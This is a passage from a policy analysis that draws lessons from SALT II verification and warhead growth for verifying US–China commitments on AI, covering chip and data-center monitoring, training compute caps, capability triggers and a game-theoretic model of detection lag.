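Article XV added promises not to interfere with the other side's national technical means of verification and not to deliberately hide forces from them. These promises were easy to keep because neither government had to change how it normally built or overhauled its weapons.

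### The dispute over missile telemetry

The promise not to conceal worked less well for missile tests. During a test flight, a missile radios performance data, called telemetry, to the ground. Telemetry usually fills 40 to 60 channels, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The United States intercepted it to estimate a missile's size and power, and had few other sources as detailed. The Soviets had been encrypting some channels since the mid-1970s.

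American officials wanted to restrict the coding of telemetry without revealing how much they could overhear. For several years they forbade their own negotiators to mention telemetry, until a Soviet negotiator brought it up. In July 1978 the Soviets used a complex code during tests over the Pacific, Time reported that winter. In December, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised a coded test of 29 July, probably one of these, with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Gromyko did not dispute his statement that such coding would impede verification.

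The final text allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded verification of the treaty, and left each side to judge when it did. In *SALT Shakers* (1985), the defense scholar Steven Miller explained that the rule was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because a more exact rule would have forced the United States to disclose what its intelligence agencies could do.

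Soviet encryption increased sharply around 1981. In January 1984 the US government found that this encryption had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards, according to a message and fact sheet from the Reagan Library (1984). Reagan repeated the finding a year later in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. The Soviet government insisted that its encryption was within the rules and asked for more specific charges, which the United States could not easily supply without exposing its methods.

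Ralph Earle, who led the American team at the end of the SALT II talks, suspected that the Soviets encrypted more once the United States made clear that it would not ratify. He called this a "subjective view". The Soviets also had another reason to encrypt, since they had new missiles to protect, which they began testing in 1982. Miller's related point is easier to support. Because SALT II never took effect, the two governments did not develop shared habits that might have settled what the vague clause allowed.

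The encryption most weakened the rule that allowed each side one new type of ICBM. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight it could carry) differed by more than 5 percent from an existing missile's. American officials said the SS-25 had 50 percent more throw-weight than the old SS-13, which the Soviets claimed to be modernizing. The Soviet chief of staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. The Soviets also encrypted the SS-25's tests more heavily than any others. Each side could count silos from photographs, but to check a missile's performance it needed data that the other side could withhold, and most proposed limits on AI have the same problem.

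### How much checking an agreement needs

Milburn and Watman considered verification adequate if timely discovery was likely enough to deter significant violations, even if some small ones went undetected. In *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, published in Scientific American, Representative Les Aspin applied a similar standard and judged American surveillance ample. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* later objected that Soviet violations had not been deterred and were often militarily significant, citing the SS-25 as an example. The record supports Aspin on the numerical ceilings and Heritage on the rules about new missiles.

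Technical evidence alone cannot settle how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

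Governments often sign arms agreements that include no means of checking compliance. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups. Some gave an independent body the right to verify compliance, some relied on states' own reports, some provided only for consultation, and the largest group, nearly 40 percent, had no oversight. (A heading in the article describes this as 40 percent of regulated weapons, but the analysis counts agreements.) Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

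These figures suggest that governments do not always require verification before they accept a limit. They do not show that unverified limits work, because the article does not compare how well governments kept each kind of agreement. Some agreements may also lack oversight because they ban things that nobody wanted to do. Wan and colleagues call the absence of oversight a political choice "and a fragile one". Their categories are rough, since they list SALT among the treaties that built up independent inspection, although SALT II relied on national technical means.

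People designing an AI commitment would do better to ask how much a rival would gain by cheating undetected. The test that Milburn and Watman proposed implies that a commitment needs little verification if that gain would be small.

### Why AI is harder to watch

Giving a rival enough access to confirm compliance can also help it plan an attack. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies are easier to separate from civilian uses than others. A missile silo has one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who examines a fermenter may also learn commercial secrets.

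AI falls between these two examples. A data center with thousands of chips is a physical plant that needs power, cooling and equipment from a small number of suppliers. But the same data center can serve office workers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. The comparison gets worse for the verifier as the limit moves from equipment to software:

| | Missile silo | AI chip | Large training run | Model or algorithm |
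|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A fixed underground structure | A small component made in the millions | Weeks or months of work by thousands of chips | A file or an idea |
| What outsiders see | The silo itself | Factories, some sales and large sites | Power use and heat, but not their purpose | Only what someone publishes or leaks |
| Ease of moving it | Practically none | Fits in a truck | Can be spread over several sites | Can be copied quickly |
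| Civilian use | None | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive |

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that used thousands of specialized chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. Governments would first have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and set up a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly if political support appeared.

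Later researchers have kept Baker's focus on chips but found more ways a check can fail. Developers have become better at training one model across several data centers, so watching only the largest sites is no longer enough. Researchers have therefore looked for combinations of checks that do not all depend on the same equipment. Daley adds that improving one check can weaken the political case for it. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents cite that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse because it can extract more secrets from records that look harmless.

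### Six ways to verify a promise about AI

The most systematic plan for combining checks comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers mainly at the RAND Corporation. It covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier would have to establish that the other side's declared activities are what it says they are, and that it has no large undeclared ones. The authors propose six largely independent layers of verification:

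| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Someone has to build the trusted computers, and technical problems remain |
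| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Skilled liars may escape notice |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies, satellites and intercepts | Evidence is hard to share or prove |

In principle, any one layer could verify compliance if governments implemented it fully, and using several together would protect against the failure of any one. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified, but they say many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. They expect the three technical layers to remain open to evasion until research advances substantially, while the three that depend on people could offer some assurance with little preparation.

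National intelligence is the only one of the six layers that needs no help from the other government. A commitment without legal force would probably start with it, as SALT II did. Inspecting private American laboratories would require legal authority that a president may not have.

### Chips and data centers

**Chips** are the easiest part of AI to track from the start, because only a few companies make the advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through this supply chain as more reliable than searching for secret data centers. An outsider can observe the main factories and some shipments, but not where every chip ends up.

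If a country cooperated, inspectors could count the chips in each of its data centers and install cameras to check that they stayed there. This needs no new technology, but it would reveal how much computing power the country has and where it is, which a rival's military planners would want to know. Alternatively, each chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. That would expose less than an inspection, but a chip's owner could fake its location by extracting the secret key that identifies it.

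Data centers are the closest AI equivalent of missile silos. A big one takes months or years to build, and satellites can photograph its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment before it opens. But the photographs don't show what the chips inside are doing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because they are less robust evidence. Inspectors might also have to watch fairly small sites, because developers could spread training across several of them. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of about 5,000 chips that could together carry out a large training run.

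One idea in their survey closely resembles the visible differences required of Soviet tanker aircraft. Engineers would give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to anything else. The slow connection could carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of data that training across many groups requires. An inspector could then confirm, without seeing any code, that the equipment was unsuitable for large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Unlike the changes to an aircraft, the slow connection is not visible to a satellite, so someone would have to enter the building and keep watching the connection.

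### Large training runs

Many proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A government can estimate from outside whether a rival has enough equipment for a very large training run, but it usually cannot tell whether that equipment is training a new model or running an existing one.

A data center's operator could show that it had kept to a limit by keeping a register of everything its chips had done. Verifiers would check the register, then work out whether the chips' unexplained hours were enough for a forbidden run. They could check it by repeating a sample of the work and seeing whether the results matched. This would expose the developer's code, data and training methods unless they repeated the work on computers that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a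 tall order".

Another option is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip. The processor would compare the chip's activity with what its owner had declared and release only the result. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But they also judged that verifying a limit on training would be difficult, and that most of the tools they surveyed needed years of research.

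That assessment remains broadly right. In August 2026 Daley described methods that had measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six narrowly defined verification tasks. But Daley said it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring could protect secrets in the same way against a hostile government.

Daley therefore considers a weaker agreement than a cap. Each government would announce any training run above a certain size in advance and allow it to be monitored. Both could keep developing AI without being taken entirely by surprise by the other. This would appeal to governments that doubt a small lead can last, but one that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to announce its training runs.

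### A draft agreement to stop large-scale training

The most detailed draft of a strict agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these limits:

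- A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Approval and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, with no controls on smaller ones.
- A ban on keeping computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, together outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- A ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

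The chip limit supports the training limit. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and around four years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored site that kept to the chip limit could therefore train small models but would approach the forbidden level very slowly.

MIRI's thresholds are low. The 2023 American reporting rule started at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's upper limit. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its developer could not repeat the run under the agreement. People could keep using existing models. MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because improved methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute.

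Verification would begin with finding the world's AI chips through sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power monitoring and inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, until engineers developed devices that could replace some of the inspectors. The INF Treaty is a precedent for such access. To check compliance, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* But that treaty was ratified and covered a government weapons factory. Hiring inspectors would also be harder for AI. The article puts international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

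**Research on algorithms** is the hardest part of the draft to verify. Outsiders can read published papers and track hiring, but they cannot see unpublished ideas. MIRI's researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These checks would expose the industry's most valuable ideas and subject researchers to surveillance that governments could abuse, a risk MIRI's researchers acknowledge. The checks would also work less well as AI systems did more of the research, because fewer people would know about a secret project.

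The draft is a poor fit for a politically binding commitment because it needs laws that let governments register private chips and admit inspectors, and it would stop work that both countries' companies already plan to do. Limits of that kind failed early in the 1958 test moratorium and the Iran deal. The authors concede that there is no political will for the full agreement and suggest reaching it in stages. Leaders could try the first stage, transparency and other confidence-building measures, without a treaty.

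### Models in use

A rival government can test a model like any other customer once a company offers it to the public. The government will also notice when someone publishes a model's weights. It cannot see models that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

A verifier testing an unreleased model would need proof that the tested version was the one in use. Some AI chips already have a protected area that can be set up to run only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of such tests to become available soon after 2024, but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-funded government. Poor security could expose the model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Even a secure test would be limited by current evaluation methods, which are immature. Checking how a model is used after release is harder still, because the verifier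 would have to account for every copy.

### Military uses

A promise about military AI use usually concerns software, and the equipment running it looks the same whether or not the promise is kept. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will behave dangerously, and research into how models work internally has not yet produced evidence of this that experts would generally accept.

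Use in war does not always provide clear evidence either. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, where Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation which found that the likely cause was outdated information in Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses for targeting. The strike was visible immediately, but the software's role became public only through journalists' work.

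To check reliably, a rival would probably need to see the software, its test records and the orders given to its users, which no military would readily show. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal limits and point to confidence-building measures, in which governments explain their policies and plans to each other.

### Notices of accidents and other events

Governments have long promised to warn each other about events that the other side might misread. SALT II required notice before some missile launches, including any launch planned to extend beyond national territory. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a politically binding commitment, required notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1984 the US government accused the Soviet Union of giving inadequate notice of its 1981 Zapad exercise. It could make the accusation because satellites and other sources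 reveal large troop movements.

An AI accident may leave no such trace. Outsiders will probably notice if an AI system damages foreign networks, but they may never learn about a dangerous failure inside a laboratory. To send an honest notice, a government needs the company's cooperation and may have to reveal a weakness that others could exploit, though it can leave out technical details. The tools already exist, since the governments need little more than named contacts, a secure line and an agreed description of what to report.

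Weak verification matters less for an agreement to report accidents than for a limit on training. A government that conceals an accident avoids embarrassment but gains little military advantage, unless the accident would reveal a capability it wants to keep secret.

### Ranking the candidates

The ranking below favors promises that can be checked without access to the other country, and also accounts for how much harm undetected cheating would do. It is a judgment based on the tools available in 2026. If working devices for monitoring chips became available, limits on training runs would rank higher.

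| Rank | Object | Promise that could work without inspectors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident notices | Report serious AI accidents that could affect the other country | Restrains very little |
| 2 | Data centers | Declare sites above an agreed power capacity and do not disguise them | Does not show what the chips are doing |
| 3 | Models in use | Do not publish the weights of the most capable models | A breach is obvious but irreversible, and private use stays hidden |
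| 4 | Chips | Exchange totals for production, imports and exports | Only inspections can confirm who holds the chips |
| 5 | Large training runs | Announce runs above an agreed size in advance | A rival may doubt a declaration but can rarely disprove it |
| 6 | Military uses | Publish rules for keeping people in control | Leaders can order it, but outsiders cannot check the software |
| 7 | Research on algorithms | Discuss risks without setting a limit | Almost nothing is visible |

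Limits on data centers rank above limits on publishing model weights because a satellite can reveal a new site before it starts operating, whereas a rival would learn that weights had been published only when it was too late to stop it. The president may also lack the power to prevent publication, which would weaken a promise to limit it. A drawback of declaring data centers is that it would give a rival a list of important targets, although the rival could find most of the large sites without help.

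The two governments could strengthen most of these promises by copying Article XV of SALT II. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment. All of them were in bilateral agreements, so similar clauses would suit a US–China commitment. Each government could promise not to disguise large data centers or their power supplies, and not to interfere with the satellites that photograph them. The telemetry dispute suggests that the text should name the forbidden acts, because a general ban on whatever "impedes verification" would leave each side to judge its own conduct.

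Such a clause could not safely cover every intelligence method. A satellite can photograph a data center without touching it, but an agency that breaks into a laboratory's network to look for a secret training run can also steal the model. The laboratory could not tell which the intruder intended, and neither government is likely to promise not to interfere with such intrusions.

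## Keeping limits meaningful while AI capabilities change quickly

Even if both governments can check a limit, it may stop restraining anything important as technology improves. SALT II capped delivery vehicles, but the Soviet Union kept adding warheads while its number of vehicles stayed nearly constant. A cap on training compute has the same weakness because AI developers keep learning to get more from each operation, and they do so much faster than missile designers added warheads.

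### Warheads under the SALT II ceilings

At the start of 1979 the Pentagon counted about 9,200 American strategic warheads and 5,000 Soviet ones. Dombey's totals for 1986 were about 10,500 and 10,100. Over those years the number of Soviet delivery vehicles barely changed and the American number fell.

The Soviet arsenal may have grown by less than this suggests. Reagan's figures for ballistic missiles show a rise of only about 30 percent, because they start from a higher total for 1979. He may have counted each missile as carrying the most warheads its type could hold.

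MIRVs explain most of the Soviet growth. A silo counted as one delivery vehicle whether its missile carried one warhead or ten, so the Soviet Union could replace a single-warhead missile with a ten-warhead SS-18 without raising its count of delivery vehicles. SALT II did cap MIRVed launchers, and it allowed no more than ten warheads on a new ICBM and 14 on a submarine missile. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the Soviet buildup, the treaty limited MIRVs only moderately. SALT I had not limited them at all, and the two countries added 12,000 warheads over the following decade, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*.

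Cruise missiles had a similar effect on bombers. Under SALT II, a B-52 could carry up to 20 long-range cruise missiles and still count as one delivery vehicle, and its crew could launch them from outside Soviet air defenses. These missiles account for much of the American increase. A count that included stored weapons would not have shown this increase. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, included spares and reserves in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, which shows the American strategic stockpile shrinking from 15,156 warheads in 1979 to 14,481 in 1986.

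The SALT II ceilings lost their meaning slowly. The number of warheads per Soviet delivery vehicle rose by about 10 percent a year, or 4 percent by Reagan's figures. New missiles were also slow to arrive. The first ten American MX missiles went on alert in December 1986 after 12 years of development, and they were the first new ICBMs the United States had deployed in 16 years. The Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* reported in 1986 that the Soviet Union had nearly finished modernizing its fourth generation of ICBMs and had begun deploying a fifth. The two generations were about ten years apart.

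### How fast AI is moving

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record on it, one every seven or eight weeks. The best score rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among earlier models, which did not reason step by step before answering. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, released that February.

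Progress may have sped up again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. Epoch's trend line was at 168 for that week, and the top of its 90 percent range was almost exactly 174. A score at the edge of the range is suggestive, but it is one data point, as Bogaart and colleagues note.

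A high score does not mean that a model can replace a skilled worker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index is therefore a better guide to how fast AI capabilities are changing than to what a model could do for an army or an intelligence agency.

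The best evidence from inside a developer comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

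The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the researchers include other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

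Unreleased models made a large difference to METR's result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady pace apart from one jump. A rival government that relied on public releases might therefore notice an acceleration months late.

Algorithmic efficiency matters most for a cap on training because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated this effect by distinguishing gains due to better software from those due to larger training runs. Its researchers calculated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about threefold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

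Efficiency may now be growing much faster at the leading companies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and efficiency. If better software alone doubled the pace of overall progress, efficiency would have to improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Its growth would then rise from threefold a year to between 16-fold and 27-fold a year. This range is inferred from METR's estimate for one company, so it should carry less weight than the older threefold figure.

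American AI models lead Chinese ones by a matter of months. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot in July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, a score American models had passed in March, a little over four months earlier. Given Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K3, the gap could be anywhere from three to seven months, which is consistent with the six months that Scher and colleagues gave in 2025. It may have widened since, because the American record rose by more than 11 points between June and November. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

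### How a fixed training cap erodes

Suppose two governments agree to cap each training run at C operations, and efficiency grows g-fold a year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken C × gᵗ operations when they signed, a quantity called effective compute. If g is 3, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP permits 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute after two years, even if no company exceeds the cap.

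The result depends heavily on g:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (low end of the 2024 range) | 1.8 × C | 3.2 × C | 5.8 × C |
| 3-fold (central estimate) | 3 × C | 9 × C | 27 × C |
| 5.3-fold (high end) | 5.3 × C | 28 × C | 150 × C |
| 16-fold (if METR's acceleration is real and lasts) | 16 × C | 260 × C | 4,100 × C |

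Technical improvement of 10 percent a year took about seven years to halve the effect of the SALT II limit on delivery vehicles, but a training cap loses half its effect in less than eight months when the technology improves threefold a year.

An eroding cap still slows progress. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity the world adds each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024. If training runs grew at that rate without a cap, effective compute would rise 7.5-fold a year, or 56-fold in two years. With the cap, it would rise ninefold over the same two years.

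The formula may overstate the erosion, because developers discover some improvements by experimenting with very large training runs, which the cap would stop. It may also understate the erosion, because, as Daley points out, a reasoning model can gain new abilities without a new training run when its operator gives it more computing power to work on each answer. A government could comply with the cap and use its spare chips this way.

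### Falling caps, capability triggers and renewals

**A falling cap** would offset the erosion. To keep effective compute constant, the cap after t years would have to be C/gᵗ. With g at 3, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. The governments would argue about g. If they assumed 3, effective compute would still triple in two years if the true figure was 5.3, and would fall by almost two thirds if it was 1.8.

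Neither government could easily settle that argument, because efficiency methods are among companies' most closely guarded secrets. A common cap would also favor the country with the better methods, since it could do more with the same number of operations. China might suspect that the United States wanted a steep schedule for that reason, or the United States might suspect China if Chinese developers, short of chips, had become more efficient.

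SALT II's falling cap on delivery vehicles never produced the Soviet cuts it required. A falling cap on training compute would be easier to accept in one respect, because nobody would have to destroy anything. But companies would still have to train with less compute each year after building data centers to use more.

**A capability trigger** would apply when a model could do something dangerous, however much compute its developer had used. Efficiency gains would not erode it, because it is tied directly to what the governments fear. But the governments would find it hard to agree that a model had reached it. Epoch's 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score is five points wide, about as much as the record score rises in four months. If the trigger were a score of 157, neither side could tell from this test whether Kimi K3 had reached it.

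Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that has already caused a disagreement. The company meets it if it observes that AI has made capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI helped much with research, or if it expects this to happen. Anthropic had just said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold when Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, concluded on 6 November 2026 that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed in current models.

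In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an earlier warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and other confidential data, whereas rival governments would have less access and more reason to distrust each other. Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold may also get harder, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

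The third option is **a short renewal period**, after which the limit lapses unless both governments confirm or revise it. Daley recommends short, revisable cycles for the joint technical tests that would support an AI agreement, and the same reasoning applies to the limit itself. To revise a cap before its effective level doubled, the governments would have to meet about every eight months with g at 3, and every five months with g at 5.3. The MIRI draft addresses this by letting the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect and by keeping the number of governments that must agree small.

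Each renewal would also give opponents a chance to attack the agreement, as the arrival of each new Trident submarine did under SALT II. The side gaining from current trends could threaten to let the agreement lapse unless it got better terms. Renewing about once a year may be a reasonable compromise, with an earlier meeting if either side reports a large jump in efficiency.

### How long a violation can go unnoticed

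Even a well-chosen limit fails if one side can gain enough by breaking it before the other responds. A simple repeated game shows how detection lag affects this choice. In each month, a government receives one of three payoffs:

- R if both sides keep the limit.
- T, the temptation payoff, while it violates the limit and the other side has not yet responded.
- P after the agreement has broken down and both sides race.

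T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now. It is low if leaders are impatient or doubt that the agreement will last. L is the detection lag in months.

Keeping the limit indefinitely is worth R/(1 − δ). Violating it brings T for L months and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δᴸ) + Pδᴸ]/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

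R ≥ T(1 − δᴸ) + Pδᴸ,

which rearranges to

**δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With the common textbook values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.98, a payoff a year away keeps 78 percent of its value, and restraint is stable with a lag of up to about 34 months. If δ is 0.90, the same payoff keeps only 28 percent of its value, and restraint is stable only if the lag is under seven months.

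SALT II probably met this condition comfortably, because satellites could usually reveal a new weapon well before it was ready. An AI training run may take only weeks or months, so a violator could finish one before the other side noticed. Faster progress also makes the condition harder to meet. A government that expects AI to transform military power within two years has little reason to value the agreement's benefits in five, which lowers δ. It may also expect to gain more by cheating, which raises T. If T rises from 5 to 9, the longest stable lag falls from 34 months to 14 at a δ of 0.98, and from under seven months to under three at 0.90.

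#### When the violator keeps its lead

The calculation so far assumes that the violator loses its advantage once the other side responds. If it keeps a lasting lead, breakdown is less costly for it, and P rises towards R. The table gives the longest lag, in months, at which restraint remains stable with T = 5 and R = 3:

| Violator's payoff after breakdown (P) | δ = 0.98 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
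| 1 | 34.3 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 20.1 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When P equals R, any delay in detection makes cheating worthwhile, so no achievable detection speed is enough. When P is higher than R, even instant detection would fail to deter cheating.

The key question is whether a lead in AI would last. Cotra argues that progress could keep accelerating, because each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. A country with a lead of a few months might then keep pulling away. The public record gives some reason to doubt this, since Chinese developers have so far matched American models within months despite having far fewer chips. But that record covers a period in which AI did much less of the research, and it leaves out unreleased models.

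A government that fears a violator would gain a lasting lead can try to reduce that lead. It could hold enough chips and trained staff in reserve to resume large-scale training at once, but the other side might see this reserve as preparation for cheating. Earlier detection also helps if it comes before the model is finished. Daley warns that a system which finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", and recommends monitoring during training.

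#### What the model leaves out

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the real payoffs, and an inspection agency should not treat the 34 months as a target. The model is useful for showing which changes make restraint more fragile.

The model assumes that the other side eventually detects every violation and never raises a false alarm. The long dispute over Soviet nuclear tests shows that this is unrealistic, and a government that withdrew at the first suspicious reading would abandon many sound agreements. The model also treats a breach as the end of cooperation, but the United States continued to observe most SALT II limits for years after accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

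The model is also too pessimistic about AI agreements in one respect, because its formula assumes that the temptation payoff begins in the first month, while a real violator gains nothing from a training run until the AI system works. Other omissions make it too optimistic. It includes only two governments with fixed preferences, and leaves out companies that might cheat without permission, a third country that could catch up, and new discoveries that change the payoffs partway through.

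### Whether speed favors informal promises

The pace of AI is also a reason to make limits informal. NTI dates the basic framework of SALT II to November 1974, four years and seven months before the treaty was signed. An AI treaty signed in December 2026 after the same delay would be based on a framework from May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Correcting a badly chosen unit can take even longer. In May 1982 Reagan proposed to count warheads directly and cut those on ballistic missiles by about a third, to 5,000 on each side, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control*. The two governments did not sign the resulting treaty, START, until July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994. By contrast, Gorbachev answered Bush's informal promise on tactical weapons in eight days. Leaders can revise a political promise as soon as they agree on new wording,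 without another Senate vote.

The ease of revising informal limits is a good argument for using them in a first AI agreement, but the SALT II record weakens it. Reagan's no-undercut pledge was informal, so he could have offered to update it at any time. Instead, both governments kept using the 1979 limits while the number of warheads grew within them. Neither side could be sure that reopening one limit would leave the others intact.

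An informal promise is easier to leave, but in the detection model this means that violations may have to be detected faster. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.98 and there is a 5 percent chance each month that one government will drop the promise for unrelated reasons, such as an election or a trade dispute. The effective discount factor then falls to about 0.93, and the longest detection lag at which the promise stays stable shrinks from 34 months to under ten.

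Some treaties can also be changed quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can tighten existing controls by a collective decision, without new ratifications. The change normally takes effect six months after formal notice. Two governments could do something similar in a political commitment by agreeing at the start on how to measure capabilities and when to revise the numerical limit, so that only the limit would need to change later.

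## Writing the terms, handling complaints and ending the commitment

Reagan's no-undercut pledge of 1982 was one clause in a speech. It took its definitions from an unratified treaty, and complaints went to a commission created under a different treaty. It had no end date, no review schedule, no list of permitted responses to a breach and no notice requirement for leaving. Two governments making a promise about AI would have no earlier text to borrow, so they would have to settle these points themselves.

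### One text or two statements

In 1986, Reagan asked for a study of replacements for SALT. His directive, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, listed a treaty, an executive agreement, or "parallel political commitments" like those of 1982 as possible forms. Governments can make parallel statements quickly, and the 1982 statements were precise enough because both governments referred to the same signed text.

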